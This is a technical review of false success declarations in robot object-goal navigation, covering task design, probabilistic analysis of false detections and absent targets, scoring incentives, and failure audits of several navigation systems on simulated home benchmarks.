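# False success declarations in robot object search: stopping at the wrong object or at one that is not there

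## How an object search ends, and how it can end wrongly

Object-goal navigation (ObjectNav) is the task of finding any instance of a named object category, such as a bed or a potted plant, in an unfamiliar building and stopping near it. A household robot has to reach an object before it can do nearly anything with it, such as fetching or opening it. Most ObjectNav research uses simulation, in which a program called the agent steers a virtual robot through a three-dimensional model of a home and receives the images that the robot's camera would take. Fewer studies use physical robots.

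Some searches fail openly, when the time runs out. Others end in a false success declaration, in which the agent stops and reports that it has found the target when it has reached something else. An agent looking for a bed may have mistaken a sofa for one, or the building may have no bed at all. Whoever sent the robot gets the same message as after a real find.

Agents declare success because the designers of the task require it. In some early navigation tests, the simulator ended the episode and counted a success as soon as the agent came close enough to its goal. *On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents* (Anderson, Chang et al., 2018) argued against this practice because an agent could stumble on the goal without registering that it had arrived. The paper recommended having the agent end the episode itself with a special action and scoring its position at that moment, even if it had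 been closer earlier. *ObjectNav Revisited* (Batra, Gokaslan et al., 2020) applied the idea to object search, where the stop action indicates that the agent "believes" it has reached the object.

### One episode

An episode begins with the agent at a random spot, facing a random direction, in a building that is new to it. *HM3D-OVON* (Yokoyama, Ramrakhya and colleagues, 2024) describes a typical setup. The virtual robot has the dimensions of a real one called Stretch, with its camera 1.31 m above the floor. At every step the agent receives a colour image, a depth image (which gives the distance to each visible surface), its displacement and heading since the start, and the name of the goal category. It then picks one of six actions: move forward 0.25 m, turn 30 degrees left or right, tilt the camera 30 degrees up or down, or stop. The episode succeeds if, within 500 steps, the agent stops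 no more than 1 m from any object of the goal category.

In *StopWatch*, Liu, Tian and colleagues (2026) compared two systems searching the same home for a flower vase. Their own system came within 0.25 m of the vase at step 59 and stopped at step 60. The other, a navigation policy called LightNav-0, got equally close at step 40, with the vase in view, but turned away. It continued for another 240 steps and then stopped 7.4 m from the vase, with 220 steps still available.

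### Where a system decides that it has found the target

Most systems follow one of two designs. A modular system uses separate parts to detect objects, map the space, choose where to explore, and decide when to stop. *VLFM* (2023), a well-known example, builds a map from depth images and identifies frontiers, the edges between explored and unexplored space. A vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text as input and usually produces text, scores how promising each area looks for finding the target object, and the robot heads for the best frontier.

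Meanwhile an object detector checks the camera images. Yokoyama and colleagues describe the system as exploring until the detector reports the goal category. The depth camera then supplies the object's coordinates, and a separate walking routine takes the robot there and calls the stop action. So the system decides that it has found the target at the moment of detection, possibly from several metres away. Designers usually control this decision with a detection threshold, the confidence score above which the system treats a detection as the target. If a sofa scores high enough as a bed, a robot looking for a bed walks to the sofa and declares success. They can also add a verifier, a second model or procedure that checks a candidate (a detected object that may be the target) before the robot stops.

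A policy trained end to end has no separate step for deciding that it has found the object. One network, now often a VLM with further training, takes in the camera images and the goal's name and outputs the next action, which can be to stop. *Uni-NaVid* (2024) presents a policy of this kind that works from video. Liu and colleagues trained another for comparison by behaviour cloning, in which a network learns to reproduce the moves of an expert, here a program that explores until it can approach the goal. Each demonstration contains exactly one stop. Their full training collection holds about 3.1 million demonstrations and 250 million frames, or roughly one stop in 80 frames, and those stops cover only the categories that served as training goals. The network has to learn from them what arriving at an object looks like. The verdict "found" exists only as the probability that the network gives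 to the stop action, so there is no detection score to inspect.

Some systems fall between the two designs. *Learning to Terminate in Object Navigation* (Song, Nguyen and Lee, 2023) keeps a trained navigation policy but adds a "judge" network that estimates whether it is time to stop. The agent stops outright when the policy's stop probability and the judge's add up to at least 1.5, so each must be at least 0.5. In StopWatch, a perception model writes a short text for every image, listing the objects in view and giving whether the goal is among them and roughly how far away it is. A separate policy reads the text and acts. From step 57 of the vase episode, the text placed the vase within half a metre. The stop probability then rose, and the agent stopped three steps later.

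More recently, experimenters have let general-purpose models steer without giving them extra navigation training. In *Embodied Agents Take Control*, Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave fourteen commercial multimodal models a tool for looking through the camera, a tool for moving, and a short written briefing. Each model decides when to look, where to go and when to stop.

When a robot stops wrongly, a modular system's log can show which detection sent it there and with what score. For an end-to-end policy, the investigator usually has only the route, the images and the stopping place, and must infer what went wrong from these.

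### The possible endings

Whatever the design, an episode can end in only a few ways. The table below includes NOT-FOUND, an explicit final answer that the target is absent, although most tests do not offer it. In a target-absent episode, the named object does not exist in the scene or in the specified room.

| Ending | When the target is present | When the target is absent | Score in the standard task |
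|---|---|---|---|
| Correct stop | The agent stops within the set distance of a real instance | Impossible | Success |
| False stop | The agent accepts a non-target and stops there | The same; every stop is a false stop | Failure; the absent case never arises |
| Stop too far from a real target | The agent goes for a real instance but stops outside the set distance | Impossible | Failure |
| False reject | The agent detects the real target, then dismisses or abandons it | Impossible | Failure, unless the agent returns or finds another instance |
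| Timeout | The budget runs out with no stop | The same; the agent has made no false claim but has given no answer either | Failure; the absent case never arises |
| Correct NOT-FOUND | Impossible | The agent reports that the target is absent | Not available |
| False NOT-FOUND | The agent reports a present target as absent | Impossible | Not available |

A false reject happens during an episode and does not end it. The episode may later end with a false stop at another object or with a timeout. False rejects are also hard to identify without a record of detections. LightNav-0 had the vase in view and turned away, which looks like a false reject, but its route doesn't show whether the network detected the vase and rejected it or never detected it.

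Published counts seldom separate all these cases. Liu and colleagues ran their end-to-end policy on 3,000 episodes with goal categories it had not been trained to search for. It stopped correctly in 1,569, stopped wrongly in 690 and timed out in 741. In 183 of the 690 wrong stops, the agent had earlier come within 0.25 m of an accepted viewing position for a real target. A wrong stop here is any stop that misses the success criterion, so the 690 include both false stops, where the agent accepted some other object, and stops slightly too far from the right one. Wrong stops made up 23% of all episodes and 48% of failures, but neither figure is a rate of false success declarations in the strict sense.

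The number of stops that count as "too far" depends on the success rule. AI Habitat's *Habitat Challenge 2022* (2022) required a stop within 1.0 m of any instance, measured in a straight line. The 2020 challenge that Batra and colleagues describe required a stop within 0.1 m, in walking distance, of a viewpoint, which is a place on the floor within 1 m of the object from which the object can be seen. Zhou and colleagues had a volunteer without a research background steer the virtual robot through 100 episodes in one set of scanned homes, using the same controls as the models. The volunteer succeeded in 43% of episodes with a limit of 0.1 m from a viewpoint, 79% with 0.25 m and 85% with 1 m, but judged their own success rate to be above 95%. The stops were the same under all three limits, so few of the extra failures under the strictest one can have been cases of mistaking one object for another.

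### Scores and scene collections

Two numbers dominate the literature. The success rate (SR) is the share of episodes that end with a correct stop. The other, SPL, is success weighted by path length, so that a success counts for less the longer the route was than the shortest one. Anderson and colleagues defined it over N episodes as

SPL = (1/N) Σ Sᵢ · ℓᵢ / max(pᵢ, ℓᵢ)

where Sᵢ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, ℓᵢ is the length of the shortest path from the start to the goal, and pᵢ is the length of the path that the agent took. An agent that succeeds in half its episodes by the shortest route has an SPL of 0.5. So does an agent that always succeeds but walks twice as far as necessary.

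The shortest path is a strict standard for a search, because only an agent that already knew where the object was could follow it every time. Even a human could not reach an SPL of 1 without that knowledge (Hoftijzer, Burghouts and Spreeuwers, 2024, *Language-Based Augmentation to Address Shortcut Learning in Object-Goal Navigation*). When Liu and colleagues replaced the shortest path with the route of an expert program that also has to search, their own system's score on one benchmark rose from 36.5 to 50.7 out of 100, while its success rate stayed at 69.6%.

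Neither number distinguishes one failure from another. Batra and colleagues note that an agent that travels 30 m through a building and stops just outside the permitted radius scores the same zero as one that never moves. A false stop and a timeout also both score zero, although they are far from equal for the owner of a real robot. An agent with ten steps left and one doubtful candidate in front of it therefore loses nothing by declaring success, and it may gain a point.

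Most of the simulated tests draw on four collections of buildings:

- Gibson contains 572 scanned real spaces, with object labels for 35 homes.
- Matterport3D, or MP3D, consists of scans of 90 buildings, among them private homes, offices, churches and libraries.
- HM3D, short for Habitat-Matterport 3D, is a larger collection of scanned real interiors. The 2022 challenge used 120 of its scenes and AI Habitat's *Habitat Navigation Challenge 2023* (2023) used 216, so two results "on HM3D" may come from different sets of homes.
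- HSSD, the Habitat Synthetic Scenes Dataset, contains homes that human designers modelled on a computer.

The number of goal categories also varies. The usual HM3D task has six (chair, couch, potted plant, bed, toilet and television), the MP3D task has 21, and Yokoyama and colleagues expanded the set for HM3D scenes to 379 categories.

### The guarantee that the target exists

In all these standard tasks, the requested object is present unless the object labels are wrong. Yokoyama and colleagues generate each episode by choosing a goal category and then a starting point with at least one instance on the same floor, between 1 and 30 m away on foot. They also exclude objects that fill less than 5% of the camera's view from every position within 1 m. Batra and colleagues report that all twelve target categories in RoboTHOR, a set of simulated apartments with physical counterparts, appear in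 every scene.

In Zhou and colleagues' briefing for object search, the model must search the building until it finds the target, and the stop action "declares you have found the target". The briefing gives no way to report that the target is missing. An agent that had searched every room and correctly concluded that the target was not there could only wander until its budget ran out or falsely declare that it had found the target.

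The success rate from such a test limits how common false stops can be while the target is present, since they cannot exceed the share of episodes that fail. This limit is now fairly tight for the best systems. Zhou and colleagues measured a success rate of 91% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 89% for their human tester on 100 episodes in HM3D homes, where success required stopping within 1 m of a viewpoint. At most 9% of Astra's episodes can have ended in a false stop.

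The same 91% success rate puts no limit on how often an agent falsely declares success in a home without the target. Of two agents with that score, one could search such a home until its budget ran out, while the other could stop every time at the nearest look-alike (a non-target that the detector mistakes for the target). Only tests that include absent targets can distinguish them. False declarations are probably also more likely when the target is absent, because finding a real target ends the search, whereas without one the agent keeps meeting look-alikes for as long as it searches.

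## What probability theory predicts about false finds and absent targets

A detector that seldom errs on a single image can still err often over a whole search, because a search involves many images. Suppose that the building does not contain the target, that each view has a probability q of producing a false detection, and that errors in different views are independent. The chance that n views produce no false detection is then (1 − q)ⁿ, and the chance of at least one is

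1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If q is 1%, the chance of at least one false detection is about 63% over 100 views and 99% over the 500 steps of a standard episode, with a new image at every step. If q is 0.1%, the chances are about 10% and 39%. Keeping the risk below 5% over 500 views would require a detector that errs only about once in 10,000 views. If a system commits to the first detection above its threshold, these figures are also its chances of falsely declaring success. At q = 1%, an agent that reaches a real target after 20 views has run a risk of 18%.

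Some real detectors have had much higher error rates. Zheng (2023), in *Generalized Object Search*, tested the YOLOv5 detector in simulated household rooms, using 30 random camera positions per room. For the twelve kinds of object the robot would later search for, the false-positive rate ranged from 2.4% (candles) to 11.5% (bowls), and the true-positive rate from 29% (candles) to 88% (pillows). If errors were independent, even the 2.4% rate would produce at least one false candle detection in 91% of 100-view searches, where 100 is the step limit in Zheng's tests. YOLOv5 dates from 2020, so these rates are weak evidence about current detectors, but they show why a robot with such a detector shouldn't stop at the first detection.

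### Errors that repeat from view to view

Errors in different views are correlated, because a detector's response depends on the lighting, the background and the look of the particular object, which hardly change between one image and the next. *Modelling Observation Correlations for Active Exploration and Robust Object Detection* (Velez, Hemann and colleagues, 2014) describes the extreme case of a robot that stands still before a static scene. The robot gets almost the same response every time, so after a handful of images it learns nothing new.

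False detections accumulate differently when they are correlated. Suppose a detector's only fault is that it mistakes one model of sofa for a bed. One home in ten has this sofa, and there it appears in a tenth of all views. The false-detection rate averaged over all homes is again 1% per view, but the chance of a false detection during a 100-view search is about 10%, instead of the 63% expected if errors were independent, because nine homes in ten cannot produce one. In the tenth home, a false detection is almost certain in every such search. The average rate per view therefore doesn't determine how often searches end falsely, and a modest average can hide a few homes in which the robot nearly always fails.

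Repeated detections from the same spot are also weaker evidence than they appear. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a candidate has a 10% chance of being the target and that the detector responds five times as often to a real target as to a look-alike. One detection raises the chance to 36%. If the views were independent, a second would raise it to 74% and a third to 93%. If all three images come from the same spot, the chance stays close to 36%, and a robot that treats them as independent will be far too confident when it stops at a look-alike.

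Velez and colleagues built this discount into a robot's calculations. In the simpler of their two models, a new view counts as independent with probability d/3, where d is the distance in metres from the nearest earlier viewpoint, and views at least 3 m apart count as fully independent. This probability sets how far the belief moves towards the value an independent view would justify. In the example above, a second detection from 1.5 m away would raise the chance from 36% to about 55%. They chose the 3 m threshold empirically, and their second model learns from data how quickly the correlation fades.

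### How much to trust a reported find

When a robot reports success, the chance that the target exists depends partly on how often people ask for things that are there. A hypothetical robot reports success in 90% of searches where the target is present and 30% of searches where it is absent. If the target is present in 100 of 200 searches, the robot reports success in 90 of those and in 30 of the other 100, so the target exists in 90 of 120 reported successes, or 75%. If the target is present in only 20 of the 200, the same robot reports success in 18 of those and in 54 of the other 180, and the chance falls to 18 in 72, or 25%.

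This is Bayes' rule, which for a reported find reads

P(present | report) = π·a / (π·a + (1 − π)·b)

where π is the share of valid requests, a is the report rate when the target is present and b the rate when it is absent. The table keeps a at 90% and compares two values of b, all of them illustrative.

| Share of valid requests | Target exists, if b = 30% | Target exists, if b = 5% |
|---|---|---|
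| 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 90% | 96% | 99% |
| 50% | 75% | 95% |
| 10% | 25% | 67% |

Standard benchmarks correspond to the top row, where b has no effect. In the other rows, b matters more than a. A report multiplies the odds that the target exists by a/b, which is 3 here. Raising a from 90% to 100% increases that factor only to 3.3, whereas halving b doubles it.

The chance that the target exists is also only an upper limit on the chance that the robot has found it. If the robot had stopped at the wrong object in 10 of the 90 reports from homes with the target, only 80 of the 120 reports in the first example, or 67%, would be correct. Many household requests may well be for missing objects, since people tend to ask for help after they have looked in the obvious places.

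### How much an unsuccessful search proves

The same rule applies when the robot sees nothing. Suppose that the target is as likely to be in a room as not, that one look detects a present target two times in three (a recall of two thirds), and that the detector never raises a false alarm. A present target escapes one look with probability 1/3, while an absent one always does. After one miss, the chance that the target is there is

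(½ × ⅓) / (½ × ⅓ + ½) = 25%

After a second miss it falls to 10%, and after a third to just under 4%.

These illustrative figures hold only if the looks are independent. If the detector misses the same third of targets every time, perhaps because they are behind a cupboard door, the chance that the target is there stays at 25% no matter how often the robot looks. The figures also depend on a correct estimate of the robot's recall. If the true recall were one third, two misses would leave a 31% chance that the target is there, not 10%. *Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447* (2014), about the Bayesian planning of an undersea search, notes that planners often have to rely on subjective estimates of what their sensors can detect, because nobody has tested the sensors against the object they are looking for. A mistaken starting belief can also make the results wrong. *The true detection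 probability versus the subjective detection probability* (2026) proves that the detection probability a searcher computes may differ from the true one throughout the search.

Coverage, the share of a room's area or objects that the agent has seen, also limits how confident the agent can be that the target is absent. Suppose the target is initially as likely to be present as absent. If an agent with a perfect detector checks 80% of the places where the target could be and doesn't find it, there is still a 17% chance that the target is in the rest.

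Absence generally takes more evidence than presence. Nitinawarat and Veeravalli (2014), in *Universal Scheme for Optimal Search and Stop*, analyse a search over M locations in which the target is at one of them or nowhere. The searcher chooses each location in the light of earlier readings, stops at a time of its choosing, and then either names a location or declares the target missing. As the permitted error probability P approaches zero, the smallest achievable average number of looks approaches

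- ln(1/P) / D(μ‖π) if the target is present
- M · ln(1/P) / D(π‖μ) if it is absent

Here μ is the distribution of sensor readings at the target's location, and π (no longer the share of valid requests) is the distribution everywhere else. D, the relative entropy, measures how fast readings from the first distribution rule out the second. If the two values of D are equal, declaring absence over ten locations takes ten times as many looks as confirming a find, because absence needs strong evidence at all ten locations instead of one. The ratio approaches ten only as error rates become very small. At ordinary error rates the gap is narrower, because the looks spent locating a present target also count.

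Nitinawarat and Veeravalli also prove that a searcher can reach the optimal rate for present targets while knowing only how the sensor behaves where there is no target. Knowing how the sensor responds to the target helps only in detecting that the target is absent. In practice, this means a robot needs a good estimate of its recall mainly to declare NOT-FOUND. The proofs assume independent looks, so they do not cover a camera that keeps returning the same wrong response.

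### When declaring success pays

Whether a given probability is high enough for the robot to stop depends on what each outcome is worth. Let a correct find earn 1 point, a false one cost c points, and NOT-FOUND earn 0. If p is the probability that the candidate is the target, which already allows for the possibility that the home contains none, then declaring success earns p − c(1 − p) on average. That is more than 0 only if

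p > c / (1 + c)

The agent should declare success when its probability of being right is above 50% if c = 1, 75% if c = 3 and 90% if c = 9. An owner might choose c = 1 for a mug and c = 9 for a box of medicine.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) applies the same rule to question answering. It proposes that test instructions state a confidence threshold t and that graders deduct t/(1 − t) points for a mistake and nothing for "I don't know". An object-search benchmark could adopt this scoring if it allowed NOT-FOUND as an answer. Stating the threshold has an advantage over only training with a penalty because, as *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) points out, a model trained under one fixed penalty learns one fixed threshold. The owner of a robot trained that way could not ask it to be more careful when looking for medicine than when looking for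 a mug.

In the standard ObjectNav task, the alternative to stopping is a timeout. Suppose a correct stop earns 1, a wrong stop earns w and a timeout earns u. If an agent on its last step has probability p of being at the target, it can expect w + p(1 − w) from stopping and u from timing out. When a wrong stop scores at least as much as a timeout (w ≥ u, with w below 1), stopping is better for every p above zero. Success rate sets both w and u to 0, so the best policy at the end of the budget is to stop at the most promising candidate within reach, however unlikely it is to be the target. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* proves the equivalent for tests that mark answers only right or wrong, where abstaining is never the best response, whatever the test-taker believes. Nine of the ten language-model benchmarks in its survey grade this way.

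Suppose that in 20 of 100 episodes, an agent is about to time out beside an object that has a 10% chance of being the target. If it declared success each time, it would gain 2 successes and 18 false stops on average. Its success rate would rise by two percentage points, so anyone who compared agents by success rate alone would prefer it to one that let those episodes time out.

Before the last step, an agent can also keep looking, so it should stop only if stopping is worth more than further search. Zheng's robot gains 100 points for a correct declaration, loses 100 for a wrong one and loses 1 for every move. If it could end the search without declaring, for 0 points, declaring would be better only when p exceeded 50%. But it can only declare or keep moving. With the 5% discount per step that Zheng uses for scoring, an endless fruitless search is worth −20 points, so declaring is better once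 p exceeds 40%. Without a NOT-FOUND answer, a robot still has some incentive to guess, even if it loses points for wrong stops.

Velez and colleagues let the user set the penalties for accepting a false object and for rejecting a real one. Their planner adds the expected penalty from these decisions to a penalty for travel, so the robot detours for a better view when it expects the view to reduce the first penalty by more than the detour increases the second.

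### What search theory assumes about sensors

Search theory grew out of the US Navy's efforts to find submarines in the Second World War, and much of it accounts for missed targets but not false finds. Kress, Lin and Szechtman (2007), in *Optimal Discrete Search with Imperfect Specificity*, observe that earlier work had solved the problem of finding a target quickly when the searcher can overlook it but never makes a false detection. They extend the problem to searchers that also make false detections. In 2016, *Environmental Information Improves Robotic Search Performance* still described false alarms as seldom addressed in the literature.

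Chakraborty, Kasthurirangan and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Methods for Searching with an Imperfect Sensor*, illustrate how the usual assumptions work. They consider a robot with limited time that travels between places, each of which it can search repeatedly. They define a false-positive probability α and a false-negative probability β for every place, then set every α to zero. A single positive reading therefore proves that the target is there, and false success declarations cannot occur. If the target is at place i with probability pᵢ and the robot searches there bᵢ times, its overall chance of detecting the target is

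Σ pᵢ (1 − βᵢ^bᵢ)

The order of the looks does not affect this sum, so the robot can save travel by doing all its looking at a place in one visit. At least one best plan therefore never returns to a place. This advice can fail with a camera, because the formula treats every look as independent. According to Velez and colleagues, a second image from the same spot may add nothing, and returning by another route may justify the extra travel.

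Chakraborty and colleagues also assume that the target is somewhere on the list, so that the pᵢ add up to 1, though they mention that an extra, imaginary location could stand for absence. Whether absence is included matters a great deal once false positives are possible. Suppose there are ten places and a detector that responds to the target 90% of the time and to other things 30% of the time. The robot looks once at each place and gets a single detection, at the tenth. If the target must exist and was equally likely to be anywhere, the chance that it is at the tenth place is 70%. If there was beforehand an even chance that the target was absent, the same ten readings give only a 21% chance that it is at the tenth place, a 70% chance that it is absent, and a 9% chance that the robot missed it elsewhere. With c = 1, the robot should declare success in the first case but not in the second.

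Other work does treat absence as a possible conclusion. Pollock's *Sequential Search and Detection* (1964) formulated the search as a test of whether the target is in the region, with a strategy that minimises the expected cost of searching and of the resulting decision. In Chung and Burdick's *A Decision-Making Framework for Control Strategies in Probabilistic Search*, the searcher likewise decides first whether the target is present and then where it is. In Chung and Silvestrini's *Modeling and analysis of exhaustive probabilistic search* (2014), the searcher keeps one overall probability that the target is present, and declares the target present if that probability crosses an upper threshold or absent if it crosses a lower one.

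*Optimal Search Density for a Stationary Target Among Stationary False Targets* contains the closest analogue to the stop action. The searcher must judge each contact immediately, with known probabilities of error, and a "yes" ends the search and commits the searcher to that contact. The goal is to distribute search effort to maximise the chance of finding the real target in a fixed time, which is close to what success rate measures in ObjectNav.

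Roboticists often put such probabilities on a map. *Intermittent Information-Driven Search for Underwater Targets* (2019) assigns each cell of a grid a probability of containing a target. Its sensor model has a detection probability that falls with distance and a separate false-alarm probability. The cell probabilities need not add up to 1, so they can all be low at once, which lets the map represent an empty area. For indoor navigation, *BeliefMapNav* (2025) lowers the probability that the target is in places the camera has seen well without a detection, mainly to keep the robot from revisiting them.

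### A Bayesian agent for object-goal navigation

Castelo-Branco, Santos-Victor and Bernardino (2026), in *Integrating Deep RL and Bayesian Inference for ObjectNav in Mobile Robotics*, combined a map of this kind with a trained navigation policy. Their robot starts with a floor plan that marks which cells are occupied but not what occupies them. For each occupied cell, it stores a probability distribution over object classes and a "background" class. A detection shifts the cell's distribution towards the detected class, but a fixed share always goes to background so that a single image cannot determine the class. If a visible cell produces no detection, its distribution shifts towards background, and the shift is weaker for distant cells and for detectors that often miss objects. The researchers chose a more cautious rule than the usual Bayesian update, which adds up all the evidence and can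 produce overconfidence when detections are noisy.

Castelo-Branco and colleagues tested the system from 100 starting positions in each of two simulated scenes, an office and a two-bedroom apartment. It succeeded in 100% of the office episodes and 99% of the apartment episodes. A hand-written rule using the same map succeeded in 87% and 94%, and a random walk in 52% and 43%. These results suggest that the map and policy work well for reaching a target that exists. They provide little evidence about false declarations, because the evaluation used only one target per scene, a television in the office and a laptop in the apartment, and each scene contained exactly one instance of it. The researchers do not report false finds separately. Their training reward was 1 for success and −0.01 per step, with no penalty for a false stop. Although the map could represent an absent target by assigning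 every cell to other classes, the agent has no way to report that the target is absent.

The episode ends when the robot detects the target with a confidence above 0.8 (one figure caption gives 75%). By the payoff rule, 0.8 is the right threshold for someone who considers a false find four times as bad as a correct find is good, provided that a confidence of 0.8 means an 80% chance of being right. To make confidence match the chance of being right more closely, Castelo-Branco and colleagues adjusted the detector's confidences using a large collection of photographs. But the right adjustment depends on how common real targets are among the candidates. Suppose half the candidates in the photographs were real, but only a tenth are in the home where the robot works. A detection with a confidence of 0.8 would then be right about 31% of the time.

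## Failure audits in simulated homes that contain the target

Probability theory explains how false stops arise, but finding out how often they happen requires counting them. Several research groups have sorted a navigation system's failed episodes by cause. Most did this in a few paragraphs near the end of a paper about a new system and used their own categories, so their figures can't be compared directly.

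Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *CLOSER*, give the most precise definitions. They audited VLFM on the 1,000 validation episodes of HM3D v2, the version of the benchmark from the 2023 Habitat challenge. VLFM failed in 36.4% of the episodes. They assigned each failure to the first of these causes that applied:

1. False stop: the episode ended because the agent accepted a non-target.
2. False reject: the agent detected at least one real target, then rejected or abandoned it.
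3. Exploration failure: the agent never detected a real target within the budget.
4. Other: mainly timeouts with a candidate still undecided, and collisions that ended the run.

False stops made up 19.4% of all episodes, false rejects 13.8%, and the other two causes together 3.2%. So in more than nine out of ten failures, the agent had a candidate and misjudged it.

The order of the list affects the count of false rejects. If a robot dismisses the real bed and later stops at a sofa, the episode counts only as a false stop. If there were any such cases, false rejects happened in more than 13.8% of episodes. The count of false stops doesn't depend on the order, because an episode has only one ending. The list also has no category for an agent that goes to the real target but stops just outside the permitted 1 m, so any such episodes must be counted under one of the four headings.

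### Four audits on the same scales

Three other audits report false stops separately from other failures.

*MarvisNav* (Wang, Chan and colleagues, 2026) examines the failures of a system in which a VLM chooses between routes drawn on the camera image while separate detectors look for the target. It classifies each failed run by the recorded reason it ended: a false-positive detection, the step limit or a stuck robot. False positives accounted for 64.9% of failures on HM3D v1 (the 2022 version), 59.6% on HM3D v2 and 57.7% on MP3D.

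*ApexNav* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2025) tested a system that pools detections from several images before committing to a target. The paper counted a false positive whenever the agent stopped near a detected object and the simulator returned a failure. This happened in over 11% of episodes on each of the same three benchmarks.

*Decide Before You Move* (Feng, Xie and colleagues, 2026) audits PreNav, which receives a map of the walls and large furniture and plans its search route before the robot moves. The audit covered 600 episodes in five Gibson homes and compared the robot's last estimate of the target's position with the true positions. In 115 episodes, the estimate was more than 1 m from any real target, or the robot had a detection but could not compute a position from it. Seventy-two of these episodes ended in a wrong stop.

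Each paper reports false stops on only one scale. The others can be calculated from that figure and the success rate, and the table gives these calculated values as whole percentages.

| System | Benchmark | Episodes | Failed episodes | False stops as a share of failures | False stops as a share of all episodes | False stops as a share of declared successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLFM | HM3D v2 | 1,000 | 36.4% | 53% | 19.4% | 23% |
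| MarvisNav | HM3D v1 | 2,000 | 39.5% | 64.9% | 26% | 30% |
| MarvisNav | HM3D v2 | 1,000 | 18.8% | 59.6% | 11% | 12% |
| MarvisNav | MP3D | 2,195 | 57.9% | 57.7% | 33% | 44% |
| PreNav | Gibson, six categories | 600 | 29.7% | 40% | 12% | 15% |
| ApexNav | HM3D v1 | 2,000 | 40.4% | over 27% | over 11% | over 15% |
| ApexNav | HM3D v2 | 1,000 | 23.8% | over 46% | over 11% | over 12% |
| ApexNav | MP3D | 2,195 | 60.8% | over 18% | over 11% | over 21% |

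In MarvisNav's three rows, how common false stops look depends on the denominator. They make up about the same share of failures on all three benchmarks, but as a share of episodes they are three times as common on MP3D as on HM3D v2, because the system fails three times as often on MP3D. The share of failures can also rise without any change in stopping. If better exploration turned half of the timeouts into successes, false stops would make up a larger share of the remaining failures.

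The last column is closest to what a robot's owner would notice. VLFM declared success in about 830 of its 1,000 episodes, counting only correct stops and false stops, and about 194 of those declarations were false. Almost one in four of its declarations was therefore false, although false stops occurred in fewer than one in five episodes.

### Figures that don't fit the table

Other audits leave the scale unclear or mix false stops with different errors. *A Deployable Embodied Vision-Language Navigation System with Hierarchical Cognition and Context-Aware Exploration* (2026) reports false positives of 19.7% on MP3D and 8.8% on HM3D, and describes some neighbouring figures as shares of failures. But its four kinds of failure add up to only 51.5% on MP3D and 39.2% on HM3D, so the figures must be shares of all episodes, with successes making up the rest. On that reading, false positives account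 for 38% of failures on MP3D and 22% on HM3D. The system had only 200 steps per episode, which gave it less time than the other systems to run into a look-alike.

*PSG-Nav* (2026) attributes 37.5% of its failures on HM3D to false positives that made the agent stop too early, and another 22.3% to real targets that the agent reached but did not recognise. The 37.5% share would equal 7.5% of all episodes for a system that succeeds 80% of the time, and 15% for one that succeeds 60%.

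*CovNav* (2026) attributes 45.5% of failures on Gibson, 52.3% on HM3D v1 and 48.8% on HM3D v2 to perception, after excluding episodes it classes as anomalous. This category includes both premature stops caused by look-alikes and timeouts caused by missed targets. *BeliefMapNav* attributes 48.3% of its HM3D failures to detection errors of both kinds. These figures are at best upper limits on the share of failures that are false stops.

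The highest percentages in this literature are calculated per candidate object rather than per episode. Wu and colleagues examined objects that the detector had already mistaken for another kind. When the detector alone made the decision, the agent accepted 79.2% of sofas detected as beds, 70.6% of stools detected as chairs, 64.8% of sinks detected as toilets and 46.3% of all other misidentified objects. These rates don't conflict with VLFM's 19.4%, because an episode may contain several look-alikes that fool the detector, or none. Wu and colleagues call both the per-candidate and per-episode figures a "false stop" rate, so readers who compare papers by that name alone may confuse the two.

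### Why the rates still differ

Even as shares of all episodes, the rates in the table run from 11% to 33%. Part of the spread comes from definitions, and PreNav's 600 episodes show how large that part can be. Feng and colleagues count 115 episodes with a wrong target detected, 30 with no detection and, by subtraction, 455 with a correct one. Of these 455 episodes, 421 succeeded. The other 34 failed at the final stop, although the robot had located a real target to within 1 m. Depending on the definition, the false-stop rate could be:

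- 12%, if only stops at a wrongly identified object count (72 episodes)
- about 18%, if every failed stop counts, as in the ApexNav audit (106 episodes)
- 19%, if every episode with a wrong final detection counts, whether or not the robot stopped there (115 episodes).

Zhang and colleagues also required the agent to stop within 0.2 m of the goal, whereas Wu and colleagues allowed 1 m, so the ApexNav audit counts more stops at the right object as false positives.

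Multi-floor buildings create another ambiguity. In the ApexNav audit, more than 13% of episodes on HM3D v1 and on MP3D failed with every target on a different floor from the starting point. ApexNav cannot map more than one floor, so the target was effectively absent. If it stopped at a look-alike in such an episode, the episode would fit both "different floor" and "false positive", and the published definitions do not determine which applies. MarvisNav's audit has no category for the wrong floor, and its VLM prompt states that the object is on the current floor and rules out taking the stairs. If the object is on another floor, the robot can only declare success falsely, run out of steps or get stuck.

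This may partly explain why MarvisNav's false-stop rate is more than twice as high on HM3D v1 as on HM3D v2, where most episodes need only one floor. The two versions also use different sets of homes, and v2 has corrected object labels, so these differences could also contribute.

The detectors also differ. PreNav used Mask R-CNN, an older detector trained on a fixed list of categories, with a threshold of 0.7. ApexNav used YOLOv7 for common objects and Grounding DINO, which accepts free-text names, for the rest. MarvisNav used the much newer RF-DETR and SAM 3. It also lowers its detection threshold whenever the VLM indicates that the target may be in view. This detects some real targets that would otherwise score too low, but presumably lets in some look-alikes too.

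The choice of goal categories can make a test easier or harder. Feng and colleagues treated beds, couches and toilets as furniture the robot already knew about, so two of the three common confusions on Wu and colleagues' list, sofa for bed and sink for toilet, could not occur. Feng and colleagues also left books, bottles, clocks and cups out of the audit because the detector handled them badly. PreNav succeeded in only 21% of episodes with those four targets. MP3D makes the test harder by using 21 categories instead of six.

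The fairest comparison is between systems on the same episodes. On the 1,000 episodes of HM3D v2, VLFM made false stops in 19.4%, MarvisNav in about 11% and ApexNav in over 11%. MarvisNav counts every failed stop as a false stop, which is a broader definition than the one used for VLFM, so the difference in definitions is unlikely to explain the gap between those two. These figures are not enough to determine which part of MarvisNav is responsible for the gap.

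### Correct stops that the simulator rejects

All these audits rely on the simulator's object labels, directly or through its success signal. If the labels are wrong, an audit can count a correct stop as a false one. Wang and colleagues show a case in which the robot reached a visible chair, but the benchmark had no matching label for it and the episode was counted as a false positive. Zhang and colleagues name missing labels as another major cause of failure for ApexNav.

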